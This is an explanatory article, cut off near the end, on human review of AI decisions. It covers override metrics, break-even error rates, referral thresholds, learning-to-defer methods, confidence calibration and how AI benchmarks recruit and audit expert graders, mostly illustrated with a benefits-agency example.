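# Human review of AI decisions in testing and use: who should review, how they give corrections, and when they should override

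## What it means for a person to review an AI decision

In human-in-the-loop review, a person, called the reviewer, examines an AI system's decision and can change it before it takes effect, or before testers count it as correct. A radiologist does this when reading a scan that software has marked, as does a caseworker when signing off a model's proposal to grant or refuse a benefit claim. An override replaces the AI's decision in one case with a different one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines the human in the loop by the power to override.

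Organisations add a reviewer because AI systems make mistakes and a person who knows the field should notice some of them. But reviewers also make mistakes, so they may change a right decision to a wrong one as well as correct the AI's errors. Whether review helps depends on how often each happens, which in turn depends on both the AI's error rate and the reviewer's skill.

### Where review happens

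In an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim point out that people use "human in the loop" to mean both supervising a system during development and checking it once it is in use. A benefits agency that wants an AI to recommend whether to grant or refuse an application would encounter review at both stages.

Human review starts with the test cases. Experienced caseworkers write them (a claimant with irregular earnings, a claim with a missing bank statement) and settle the right decision for each. Testers treat that decision, called the reference answer, as correct when they score the AI. Other caseworkers then check the cases, because if a reference answer is wrong, the AI loses marks for a correct decision. A program can then grade a bare grant or refusal by comparing it with the reference answer. But if the AI also writes a letter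 of reasons, a person has to read and judge the letter, because there is no single correct text to compare it with.

After the tests, the agency may run a trial in which the AI decides real claims as they arrive. Caseworkers decide the same claims as usual, and only their decisions take effect. When the AI and a caseworker disagree, another reviewer or a panel decides which was right, a step called adjudication. The last stage is live use, in which the AI's recommendation takes effect unless a reviewer changes it.

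In testing, the reviewer's judgement is the standard, so any disagreement counts as an AI error. In live use, there is no reference answer to check against, so the reviewer may be wrong too, and other cases are waiting for review. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* lists the practical weaknesses of live checkpoints: bottlenecks, delay, cost, tired reviewers, and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it.

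Engineers distinguish two purposes for such checks, verification and validation. Verification is checking that a system's decisions meet stated requirements, before release and at intervals afterwards. Validation is checking that the system meets the needs of its intended use. The *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes both definitions from ISO 9000, the international quality-management standard, and adds that validation requires knowledge of the use case and the organisation. Suppose the specification for the benefits AI sets a savings limit and the AI applies it correctly, so it passes verification on that point. If many claimants hold joint accounts and the specification has no rule for splitting them, the agency will still send out wrong refusals, and it takes someone who knows the claims to see why. The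 wording of these definitions may still change. NIST invited comments on them until 6 October 2026, alongside a later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

### Approving, monitoring and the ways to step in

Some reviewers approve each decision before it takes effect, which is usually called human-in-the-loop review. Others monitor a system that runs without them and step in when something looks wrong, which is usually called human-on-the-loop review. The European Commission lists both among the forms of oversight in its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between real-time oversight, in which someone can halt or change a single output before it does harm, and systemic oversight, in which someone follows the system's behaviour over many cases and may have it retrained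 or redesigned. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, while a clinical safety officer looks for trends. One person can hold both roles.

Monitors and approvers miss different things. A monitor who looks at weekly refusal rates will not catch one claimant's mistaken refusal. If ten seasonal workers are wrongly refused at ten different desks, each approver sees only one case and may not notice the pattern.

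A reviewer needs authority as much as attention. Dinstein and Kim ask whether the person in the loop may overrule the tool or only observe and report a failure. Someone who can only report is an observer, however attentive, because the claim still goes out as the AI decided it.

An override is also only one way to step in. Referral means sending a case to a person instead of letting the AI decide it, which machine-learning papers call deferral. It needs a rule for picking cases, usually a referral threshold, which is the estimated probability of AI error above which a case goes to a person. Escalation happens later, when a reviewer passes the case to someone with more knowledge or authority. Stopping the system applies to all future cases. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. An override corrects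 one claim but leaves the model unchanged, so the next claim of the same kind will probably get the same wrong recommendation.

### Four outcomes, three measures

On any one decision the AI is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | The right decision stands | The reviewer creates an error |
| **AI wrong** | The error passes | The reviewer catches the error |

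Researchers call the acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance and the rejection of right advice under-reliance; *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how studies measure them. Three rates built on the table do most of the work:

- The **catch rate** is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides.
- The **false override rate** is the share of the AI's right decisions that the reviewer overrides.
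- **Override precision** is the share of overrides in which the AI was in fact wrong.

The plain override rate is the easiest figure for an agency to collect, but it is a poor substitute for any of them. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an AI that gets 7 out of 10 decisions right and a reviewer who overrides 3. All 10 final decisions are right if the reviewer overrides the 3 errors, but only 4 are right if the reviewer overrides 3 correct decisions instead.

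Override precision is also easier to measure than the catch rate. An agency can measure it by rechecking only the overrides, which are usually few. To measure the catch rate, it also has to find the errors that reviewers missed, which are unmarked among all the accepted cases. So once a system is in live use, an agency can know a good deal about its overrides but almost nothing about its catch rate, unless someone rechecks a sample of the accepted cases.

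The table also doesn't show why the reviewer accepted the AI's answer. If the reviewer writes down an answer before seeing the AI's, others can see whether the reviewer changed it afterward. However, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred from cases where the reviewer's first answer already agrees with the AI's advice.

### One thousand benefit claims

Suppose an AI recommends granting or refusing each of 1,000 claims. A reviewer looks at all of them, catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions. Whether this reviewer is useful depends on how often the AI is wrong.

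| Of 1,000 claims | AI 90% accurate | AI 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer catches | 60 | 12 |
| Errors that pass | 40 | 8 |
| Errors the reviewer creates | 45 | 49 |
| Right decisions that stand | 855 | 931 |
| **Right after review** | **915 (91.5%)** | **943 (94.3%)** |
| Override precision | 57% | 20% |

Review raises accuracy from 90% to 91.5% with the weaker AI, but the same reviewer lowers it from 98% to 94.3% with the stronger one. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases. Accuracy falls because the stronger AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that the reviewer can wrongly overturn.

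The point where the two effects cancel is easy to find. Write $e$ for the AI's error rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false override rate. The reviewer repairs a share $ce$ of all decisions and spoils a share $f(1-e)$, so review raises accuracy when

$$ce > f(1-e), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad e > \frac{f}{c+f}.$$

For this reviewer, the break-even error rate is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%. Review raises accuracy if the AI errs more often than that and lowers it if the AI errs less often. At the break-even point, the reviewer catches as many errors as they create, so override precision is 50%. Review therefore improves on the AI's accuracy if and only if more than half of the overrides are right, a rule of thumb you can apply without knowing $c$ or $f$.

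All of this assumes that overriding a wrong decision produces the right one. That is always true when only two decisions are possible, as in the analysis by Schoeffer and colleagues. The assumption no longer holds when the agency also decides an amount, because a reviewer can replace one wrong sum with another. If only 80% of the caught errors end in the right decision, the break-even error rate rises to about 9.4%, and unsuccessful corrections have to count as no gain in the rule of thumb.

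The example also assumes the reviewer's habits stay the same as the AI improves, which is probably unrealistic. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people came to over-rely on high-performing automation and under-relied on weaker automation. A reviewer who grew more trusting of the 98% AI would create fewer errors but also catch fewer. Accuracy also treats all errors as equally harmful. With the 98% AI, review removes 12 errors and adds 49, so review could still be worthwhile if the caught errors were, on average, more than about four times as harmful as the created ones.

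Real reviewers can do much worse than this invented one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car listings were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. Three car experts had set the reference answers. Participants overrode wrong advice on 9.7% of trials and right advice on 20.8%, for a total of 30.5%. Their catch rate was therefore about 39%, their false override rate about 28% and their override precision about 32%. Their final accuracy was about 64%, eleven percentage points below the AI's accuracy alone. Reviewers with those rates would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time. The participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but the researchers excluded dealers and appraisers, so the figures don't show how professionals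 would do.

The same experiment is a good reason to report the catch rate and the false override rate separately. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, with an explanation for each. Final accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, because the second group agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. The false override rate was lower in the second group (about 23%, against 32%), but so was the catch rate (about 35%, against 44%). The difference in catch rate may be chance, since Mishra and colleagues found no detectable difference across their four displays on the trials where the AI was wrong. But there is no sign that the richer display helped people spot errors.

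### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person

By the standard used so far, review succeeds when the AI and the reviewer together do better than the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues call this complementarity. Another standard is that the pair should do no worse than the reviewer alone.

The same staff can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose the agency's caseworkers get 93% of claims right without any AI. With the AI that is right 90% of the time, they get 91.5% right, which is better than the AI alone but worse than the caseworkers alone. With the AI that is right 98% of the time, they get 94.3% right, which is better than the caseworkers alone but worse than the AI alone. An agency deciding whether to keep paying for reviewers needs to compare their results with those of the AI alone, while an agency deciding whether to add an AI to work that people already do needs to compare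 the combined results with those of the people alone.

This kind of split appears in real data. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. In three studies, the clinicians and AI together did better than either did alone. In the other four, they did better than the clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. In one of those four, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. The radiologists were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Because five of the seven studies used a simulated AI and the reanalysis was not a controlled test, the four-to-three count is an illustration, not an estimate of how often each result occurs.

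In the knee data, the radiologists' final answer went against the AI 452 times, and the AI was wrong in 203 of those cases, an override precision of 45%. In 238 of the 249 false overrides, the radiologist had started with a wrong answer and kept it. Radiologists did better when they dropped their first answer for the AI's, correcting a mistake in 46 of 67 cases.

Campagner and colleagues prove a general result that fits this pattern. Suppose the reviewer never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Then the pair beats both the AI alone and the person alone exactly when two conditions hold: the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the reviewer keeps a different answer, and the reviewer's first answer was wrong in more than half of the cases where the reviewer switches to the AI's. The first condition is the same 50% rule for override precision, and it was the one that failed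 in all four studies where the pair did worse than the AI.

Averages across the wider literature on people working with AI show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone (g = 0.53), but about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Their earlier *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) found the same pattern, mostly with older kinds of AI. The exact sizes in the newer analysis deserve some caution because it covers writing and other creative work as well as decisions, its results vary a great deal between experiments, and AI agents did the screening and data extraction with only small human audits. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons include a measurement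 of the AI alone, so the rest can show whether the AI helped the person but not whether the person helped the AI.

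## Theory: when a case should go to a person

Reviewing every decision is expensive, and reviewers who overturn too many correct decisions can lower accuracy, as the break-even example showed. An agency may therefore prefer to let the AI decide most claims and refer the rest to a person. The theory of which cases to refer began in pattern recognition, where *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for when a system should decline to classify an item, and the general relation between how often such a system errs and how often it declines.

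### Chow's rule

Under Chow's rule, a system declines to decide when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of declining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, write this out for any set of costs. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that $y$ is the right answer to case $x$, and let $\ell(y,\hat y)$ be the loss from answering $\hat y$ when the right answer is $y$. The expected loss of the best available answer is then

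$$R(x) = \min_{\hat y} \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ell(y, \hat y).$$

The system gives that answer if $R(x)$ is below the cost of declining and declines if $R(x)$ is above it.

With two possible answers and a loss of 1 for any error, $R(x)$ is the probability that the more likely answer is wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses a loss of 0.2 for declining as an example. The system then decides when one answer has a probability above 80% and declines otherwise. It treats 88% and 96% the same way, so the estimate only has to fall on the right side of the cut-off. If the loss for declining is above 0.5, the system never declines, because the more likely of two answers has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

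### A reviewer who also makes mistakes

Chow's rule puts a fixed price on declining. When the case goes to a person, the price has two parts, because the agency pays for the review and the reviewer may still get the case wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI is wrong on this case, $q$ the probability that the reviewer is wrong, $C$ the cost of a wrong decision and $r$ the cost of a review. Leaving the case with the AI has an expected cost of $pC$, and referring it has an expected cost of $r + qC$. The agency should refer when

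$$pC > r + qC, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > q + \frac{r}{C}.$$

The right-hand side is the referral threshold. If the reviewer never errs, it reduces to the threshold in Chow's rule. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows for the same two parts, an expert's errors and a separate penalty for asking.

Suppose a review costs 10 and the reviewer errs on 4% of claims.

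| Cost of a wrong decision | Review cost as a share of it | Referral threshold | Who decides a claim with a 5% AI error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% | AI |
| 500 | 2% | 6% | AI |
| 50,000 | 0.02% | 4.02% | Reviewer |

Higher stakes lower the threshold because the price of a review matters less, but they never push it below the reviewer's own error rate. If a mistake on a claim costs 50,000 and the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the expected cost of leaving the claim with the AI is 1,000. Sending it to a reviewer who is wrong 4% of the time raises that to 2,010, including the price of the review. High stakes are therefore a good reason to refer a claim only if the reviewer is better than the AI at claims of that kind.

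The formula also gives every mistake the same cost. Suppose a wrong refusal costs 500, because a family goes without money, and a wrong grant costs 100. The AI refuses one claim and grants another, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The refusal has an expected cost of 50. A reviewer who errs 4% of the time in either direction would reduce that to 15.6, including the cost of the review, so the agency should refer it. The grant has an expected cost of only 10, which is no more than the review costs, so it should stand. When wrong refusals cost more than wrong grants, the agency therefore needs a lower threshold for referring refusals.

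### When reviewers' time is the limit

Some agencies can't put a price on a review but know how many claims their staff can handle. Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of rule is still best. If the AI must decide at least 90% of claims and the agency wants the fewest errors among them, it should refer the 10% with the highest expected loss. If it wants the AI to decide as many claims as possible while keeping the error rate among them under a cap, it should refer claims in the same order, highest expected loss first, until the remaining claims meet the cap. Ties at the cut-off may need a random draw.

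A fixed quota requires less of the AI's confidence scores than a cost threshold does. The scores only have to rank the claims correctly, so an AI that overstates its confidence by the same amount on every claim still refers the right ones.

These proofs leave out the reviewer's mistakes. With a fallible reviewer and a quota, the agency should rank claims by the gap $p - q$ rather than $p$ alone, because referring a claim doesn't help if the reviewer is just as likely to get it wrong. A quota also implies a price for each review. If a mistake costs 500 and the quota raises the cut-off from 6% to 10%, the agency is acting as if each review cost 30 instead of 10. That figure may be useful when the agency argues for more staff.

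### Learning who is better at what

So far we have assumed that the reviewer has the same error rate on all claims. Real caseworkers are better at some claims than at others. Suppose the AI errs on 8% of claims from each of two groups, seasonal workers and company directors, while the caseworker errs on 2% of the seasonal workers' claims and 12% of the directors'. A threshold on the AI's confidence treats the two groups alike, although the caseworker should decide the seasonal workers' claims and the AI should decide the directors'.

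Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate such differences from past cases. Each training record holds the case $x$, the right answer $y$ and the expert's answer $m$. The method trains a classifier $h$, which answers cases, and a referral rule $s$, which equals 1 when the case goes to the expert. In Mozannar and Sontag's basic version, the loss is the overall error rate of the pair:

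$$L(h,s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[s(x)=0] + \mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[s(x)=1]\big].$$

The first term counts the AI's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's errors on the cases the expert receives. The rule that minimises this loss refers a case when

$$P(m = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_{y'} P(y' \mid x),$$

so the decision goes to whoever is likelier to be right on this case. With a charge for asking, the expert's advantage also has to cover the charge, which gives the referral threshold again, except that $q$ now varies from case to case.

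This loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss in which "refer" is one more possible answer. They prove that minimising the smooth loss leads to the same optimal rule if the model is flexible enough to represent that rule.

A simpler approach is to train the AI on its own first, then refer a case whenever the expert is estimated to be more likely to be right than the AI. Mozannar and Sontag show with a constructed example how this can fail. The data contain two groups, the expert is always right on the larger one, and the AI can only separate answers with a straight line. If the AI is trained on all the data, it will probably learn a line that fits neither group well. Training it together with the referral rule leaves the larger group to the expert and fits the line to the smaller one.

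It is less clear how much this matters for a large modern model. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) prove in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that the worst-case loss from training in stages shrinks as the classifier becomes more complex relative to the referral rule. Training in stages also makes better use of the records most organisations have. An agency may have the right answer for 100,000 old claims but a particular caseworker's answer for only a few hundred. It can train the classifier on all 100,000 and the referral rule on the few hundred.

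### Several reviewers, new reviewers and small budgets

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) shows that, with several experts, the best rule is for the AI to keep a case when it is more likely to be right than every expert, and otherwise to pass it to the expert most likely to be right. These probabilities are hard to estimate. With one common training loss, the estimate of an expert's accuracy can exceed 100%, and an error in the estimate for one expert affects the estimates for the others. The paper proposes an alternative that estimates each expert's accuracy separately, which avoids both problems in theory but had trade-offs in practice.

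Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) address a different gap in the training methods. Earlier methods for several experts were not guaranteed to find a combination of classifier and referral rule that makes no errors, even when one was available. Mao and colleagues construct loss functions that provide this guarantee under mild conditions.

All of these methods need records of what each expert would have answered, which cost money to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this cost by querying at most one expert per training case, most often on cases where the referral rules still under consideration differ most. In the paper's experiments, this matched the accuracy of the standard approach with under 40% of the expert queries. The method reduces queries only during training and does not ration caseworkers' hours once the system is live.

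*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds the choice of what information to give the reviewer. A fraud team, for example, can review a transaction as it stands or pay for more details first. For each expert, the best policy finds the option with the lowest total of expected errors and fees, including the option of buying nothing, and then compares the experts on those totals. An expert who seems the weaker choice without the extra details may be the better choice with them.

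Both DeSalvo and Montreuil treat their experts as fixed, so their results don't cover a caseworker who improves with practice or leaves the job. Charusaie and colleagues come closer to this problem. In their example, a hospital installs a system for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Before the system can refer cases well to the hospital's radiologists, it needs data on each radiologist's strengths and weaknesses. Charusaie and colleagues design a procedure that picks the most informative X-rays for this purpose, so that each radiologist has to read fewer. An agency with high staff turnover would have to repeat something like this for every new reviewer, or use an average across reviewers.

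### Referring when more than one answer is plausible

Conformal prediction offers another way to choose which cases to refer. It produces a set of plausible answers, built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. The agency lets the AI decide when the set contains exactly one answer and otherwise refers the case to a person.

To build the sets, the agency holds back some past claims with reference answers, say 99. For each claim, it subtracts the probability the AI gave to the right answer from 1 to get an error score. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.70, the set for a new claim includes every answer to which the AI gives at least a 30% probability. If the AI gives 85% to grant and 15% to refuse, the set contains only "grant", and the AI decides the claim. If it gives 60% and 40%, the set contains both answers, and the claim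 goes to a caseworker.

With only two possible answers, this amounts to Chow's rule with a different way of choosing the cut-off. The agency picks how often the sets should contain the right answer, without weighing the costs of errors and reviews.

The 90% coverage rate applies to all claims together, and an agency could also easily misread it as the AI's accuracy on the claims it decides alone. A set with both answers can't miss, so every miss falls on a claim with a single answer. Suppose 400 of 1,000 claims get both answers, the other 600 get one, and 100 sets miss. The AI is then wrong on 100 of the 600 claims it decides, or about 17% rather than 10%.

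Conformal sets are probably more useful when there are many possible answers, because the reviewer also gets a shortlist. Verma and colleagues use the method to choose which experts to ask after the AI has handed off a case. Asking more than one makes sense when an extra opinion is easy to get, as when the system can message several experts at once.

### What the rules assume

A cost threshold works only if the AI's stated probabilities are right. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto point out in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that Chow proved his rule optimal for exactly known probabilities, but real systems have only estimates. If an AI overstates its confidence in one kind of answer and understates it in another, no single threshold can be right for both.

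Fumera and colleagues' remedy is a separate cut-off for each answer. They tested it on optical and radar images of farmland in England, where two classifiers had to assign 5,820 pixels to five kinds of ground, such as carrots or bare soil. Separate cut-offs gave higher accuracy than a single one at every rate of declined pixels up to 20%. But they set the cut-offs on the same pixels they used for scoring. Under those conditions, a rule with five adjustable numbers will nearly always beat a rule with one, so the size of the gain is not reliable evidence.

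*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a much more recent study, shows that a confidence score can be far from a probability. Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions put to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She tested eight versions of the set-up, which differed in, for example, whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. Their accuracy was nearly the same, between 68.2% and 70.3%. She then applied one hypothetical referral rule to all eight, flagging any label with a score below 0.99.

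| | Default set-up | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Share flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on unflagged questions | 83.6% | 68.7% |

Across the eight versions, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the questions. On 1,200 questions, that is between roughly 11 and 492 reviews, though the versions hardly differ in accuracy.

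The flags were of some use in the default set-up. The figures imply that about 55% of the flagged labels were errors, meaning they differed from the human coding, and that the flagged third of the questions contained about two-thirds of all errors. A reviewer would never have seen the other third of the errors. Of the unflagged labels, 16.4% were wrong, compared with the fewer than 1% expected if the score had been a calibrated probability. With step-by-step reasoning, nearly all the errors went unflagged.

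Yorke gives a likely reason for that last result. Her procedure reads the score at one position in the model's output, which may come before the final answer when the model reasons first. So the study doesn't show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. It also involved only one model and one task, the human labels are open to dispute, and no reviewer looked at the flagged questions. But an agency could easily make the same mistake with its own scores, and it would notice only if it checked some unflagged cases.

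An agency can use disagreement between versions of a model, instead of a confidence score, to decide which cases go to a person. This can miss errors because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In Yorke's data, all eight versions agreed on 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete results. If an agency had referred only the other 291, it would have kept 191 labels on which all eight versions agreed but differed from the human coders.

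The reviewer's accuracy is just as uncertain, and agencies measure it less often. In the earlier example, a mistake costs 500 and a review costs 10. An agency that believes its reviewers err 4% of the time will refer every claim where the AI's chance of error is above 6%. If the reviewers actually err 10% of the time, the threshold should be 12%, and referring claims between 6% and 12% costs more on average than it saves. Agencies are quite likely to underestimate reviewer error in this way, because referred claims tend to be the hard ones, and an error rate measured on ordinary claims will usually be too low for them.

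Both $r$ and $q$ depend on the workload. When the queue grows, claimants wait longer, which adds to the cost of review, and hurried caseworkers probably make more mistakes. Both effects raise the right threshold, so an agency with a backlog should refer fewer cases than the formula gives for a light workload.

These methods all estimate probabilities from past cases. Suppose Parliament changes how savings count towards a benefit, and the agency keeps using a model trained on earlier claims. The model may give a 2% error probability to claims that it now nearly always gets wrong, and no practical threshold on that probability will send them to a person. Conformal sets fail in the same way, because their coverage holds only while new claims resemble the held-back ones. The agency needs another way to refer such claims, such as a standing instruction to review every claim that falls under a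 new rule.

### Why confidence alone can't settle a disagreement

If the agency follows whichever of the AI and the reviewer is more confident, its decisions can be less accurate than either party's alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this can happen even when both have perfectly calibrated confidence.

An invented example shows how. The AI and a reviewer judge the same 1,100 claims, each without seeing the other's answer.

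| Claims | AI's answer | Reviewer's answer | AI right | Reviewer right | More confident party right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Grant, 90% | Grant, 95% | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| 50 | Grant, 90% | Refuse, 60% | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 50 | Grant, 60% | Refuse, 90% | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 500 | Refuse, 95% | Refuse, 90% | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| **1,100** | | | **1,000** | **1,000** | **990** |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, when the AI is 90% sure that a claim should be granted, it is right on 495 of 550 claims. The reviewer agrees with the AI on most of these. On the 50 where the reviewer disagrees, the AI is right only 40% of the time, although its stated confidence is still 90%. A party can therefore be calibrated on average but badly miscalibrated on the cases where the other party disagrees.

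The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the parties' stated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, including averaging and majority vote. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate party, whatever the cases are like. The only reliable rules always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain. It is then safe to follow the certain party, because a calibrated judge who is 100% sure is never wrong, but 95% confidence isn't enough. The exception suggests a division of labour in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

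The result depends on three assumptions: there are two possible outcomes, all errors count equally, and nobody has data on how the two parties' errors are correlated. It is also a worst-case result. It shows that a bad set of cases exists for each rule, but such sets may be rare. In the example above, the loss is only ten claims in 1,100.

Without the last assumption, an agency could do better than either party alone. If it had recorded who turned out to be right in past disagreements, it would see that the less confident party was right on 60 of the 100 disputed claims in this example. By following the less confident party in each dispute, it would get 1,010 claims right. Learning to defer relies on this kind of data, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Peng and colleagues mention independent errors as another exception, as when many jurors vote without influencing each other, but no one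 can guarantee that a person and an AI will err independently.

### Overruling an answer the reviewer has seen

Referral rules determine who gets a case before anyone has read it. Once a reviewer has read the claim and seen the AI's answer, they must decide whether to override it. The cost of the review no longer matters, because the agency has already paid it. The reviewer has to judge how likely the AI's answer is to be wrong, given all the information available to the reviewer and the AI.

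Suppose a caseworker has read the same file as the AI, reached an answer independently, and disagrees. If only two decisions are possible, either the caseworker or the AI must be right. Let $b$ be the probability that both get such a claim wrong. The probability that only the caseworker is right is $p - b$, and the probability that only the AI is right is $q - b$. The caseworker should therefore overrule the AI exactly when $p > q$, which means the AI errs more often than the caseworker on claims of this kind.

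If the agency referred the claim because $p$ was above the threshold, this condition already holds, and caseworkers can follow their own judgement. It may not hold where people review every claim. If the AI errs on 2% of claims like this one, the caseworker errs on 4%, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in about two-thirds of their disagreements, so reading the file differently is a poor reason to override it.

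A much better reason to send a case to a person is that the person has information the AI lacks. Charusaie and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can consult a patient's medical records while the AI has only the X-ray, and Mozannar and Sontag note that privacy rules may deny the AI access to such information. In a benefits office, the missing information might be a letter from a bank showing that the savings in the claimant's account belong to someone else.

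A caseworker needs stronger evidence to override an AI that makes fewer errors. Suppose letters like this are 30 times as common among claims the AI got wrong as among those it got right. If the AI errs on 10% of similar claims, the odds that it is wrong start at 1 to 9 and rise to 30 to 9, a probability of 77%, so the caseworker should override. If the AI errs on only 2%, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 30 to 49, a probability of 38%, so the AI is still more likely to be right.

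The answer changes again when one kind of error costs more than the other. If a wrong refusal costs 500 and a wrong grant costs 100, a caseworker should overturn a refusal once the probability that it is wrong exceeds one in six (about 17%), and a grant once that probability exceeds five in six (about 83%). The letter that left a 38% chance of error would then be enough to overturn a refusal, even though the refusal is probably correct. When the costs are this unequal, good reviewers will make many overrides that turn out to be mistaken, so an agency that judges them by override precision alone would discourage the right behaviour.

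An agency can also check whether its reviewers know something that the AI doesn't. Peng and colleagues describe a method by Alur and colleagues that finds groups of cases that one party can't tell apart but where the other party's judgement can add something. The agency would take benefit claims that the AI can't tell apart and check whether caseworkers' answers still separate the right grants from the wrong ones. If so, the caseworkers are using information that the AI lacks. Otherwise, their overrides within that group are no better than guesses.

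## Measurements of expert judgement in AI testing

An agency that uses a referral threshold needs to know how often its reviewers are wrong. It can find out only by comparing their decisions with reference answers, which also come from fallible experts. People who build tests for AI models face this problem before they can score anything, and they have published a lot about how they choose experts, how often the experts agree, and how many faults later audits found in their work.

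### How experts enter a test

Recruitment of experts usually starts with credentials. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations to write and grade realistic work tasks. Each needed at least 4 years of experience in their occupation, and the average was 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI chose fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks.

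A qualifying test then checks candidates on cases with known answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one such test. In SWE-bench, a model must fix a reported fault in real software, and programmed tests determine whether the fix works. OpenAI suspected many of the problems were unfair and asked 93 Python developers to screen them. Its own engineers first carefully labelled 50 problems, and candidates had to pass onboarding tests built from those 50.

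The developers had to judge whether each problem's description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. They rated both on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant the problem was unfit for use, and could report any other serious fault in their own words.

Reviewers then grade independently, preferably without knowing who or what produced the output. GDPval's graders saw a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the pieces and gave written reasons, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself. A grader with strong views about AI may therefore have been able to recognise AI work and rank it according to those views.

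The right rule for settling disagreements between reviewers depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose three reviewers each independently catch 60% of faulty items and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. If one flag is enough to reject an item, they catch 93.6% of the faulty items but also throw out 27.1% of the sound ones. If rejection takes two flags, they catch only 64.8% of the faulty items but throw out just 2.8% of the sound ones. OpenAI chose the one-flag rule for SWE-bench Verified because it preferred losing good problems to keeping bad ones. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used a majority vote of three senior physicians, each unaware of the others' judgements, to decide whether an AI's answer met each criterion.

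The last step is an audit, in which someone rechecks work that reviewers have approved. GDPval did this regularly while reviewers were still reviewing tasks. For several other tests, the most revealing audits came only after release.

### Credentials and measured accuracy

Credentials record what a person has done, while a scored test measures how often they are right at one particular job, so neither can replace the other. The developers who screened SWE-bench knew Python but didn't necessarily know the software projects involved, so they got time to study them. The qualifying test directly measured their ability to do the job, which was to spot unfair tests, a different skill from writing good software.

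A qualifying test can easily be too small. If a candidate gets 45 of 50 cases right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The mix of cases matters too. If a benefits agency tests caseworkers on 50 old AI recommendations, 5 of which were wrong, a caseworker who approves everything scores 90% but catches none of the errors.

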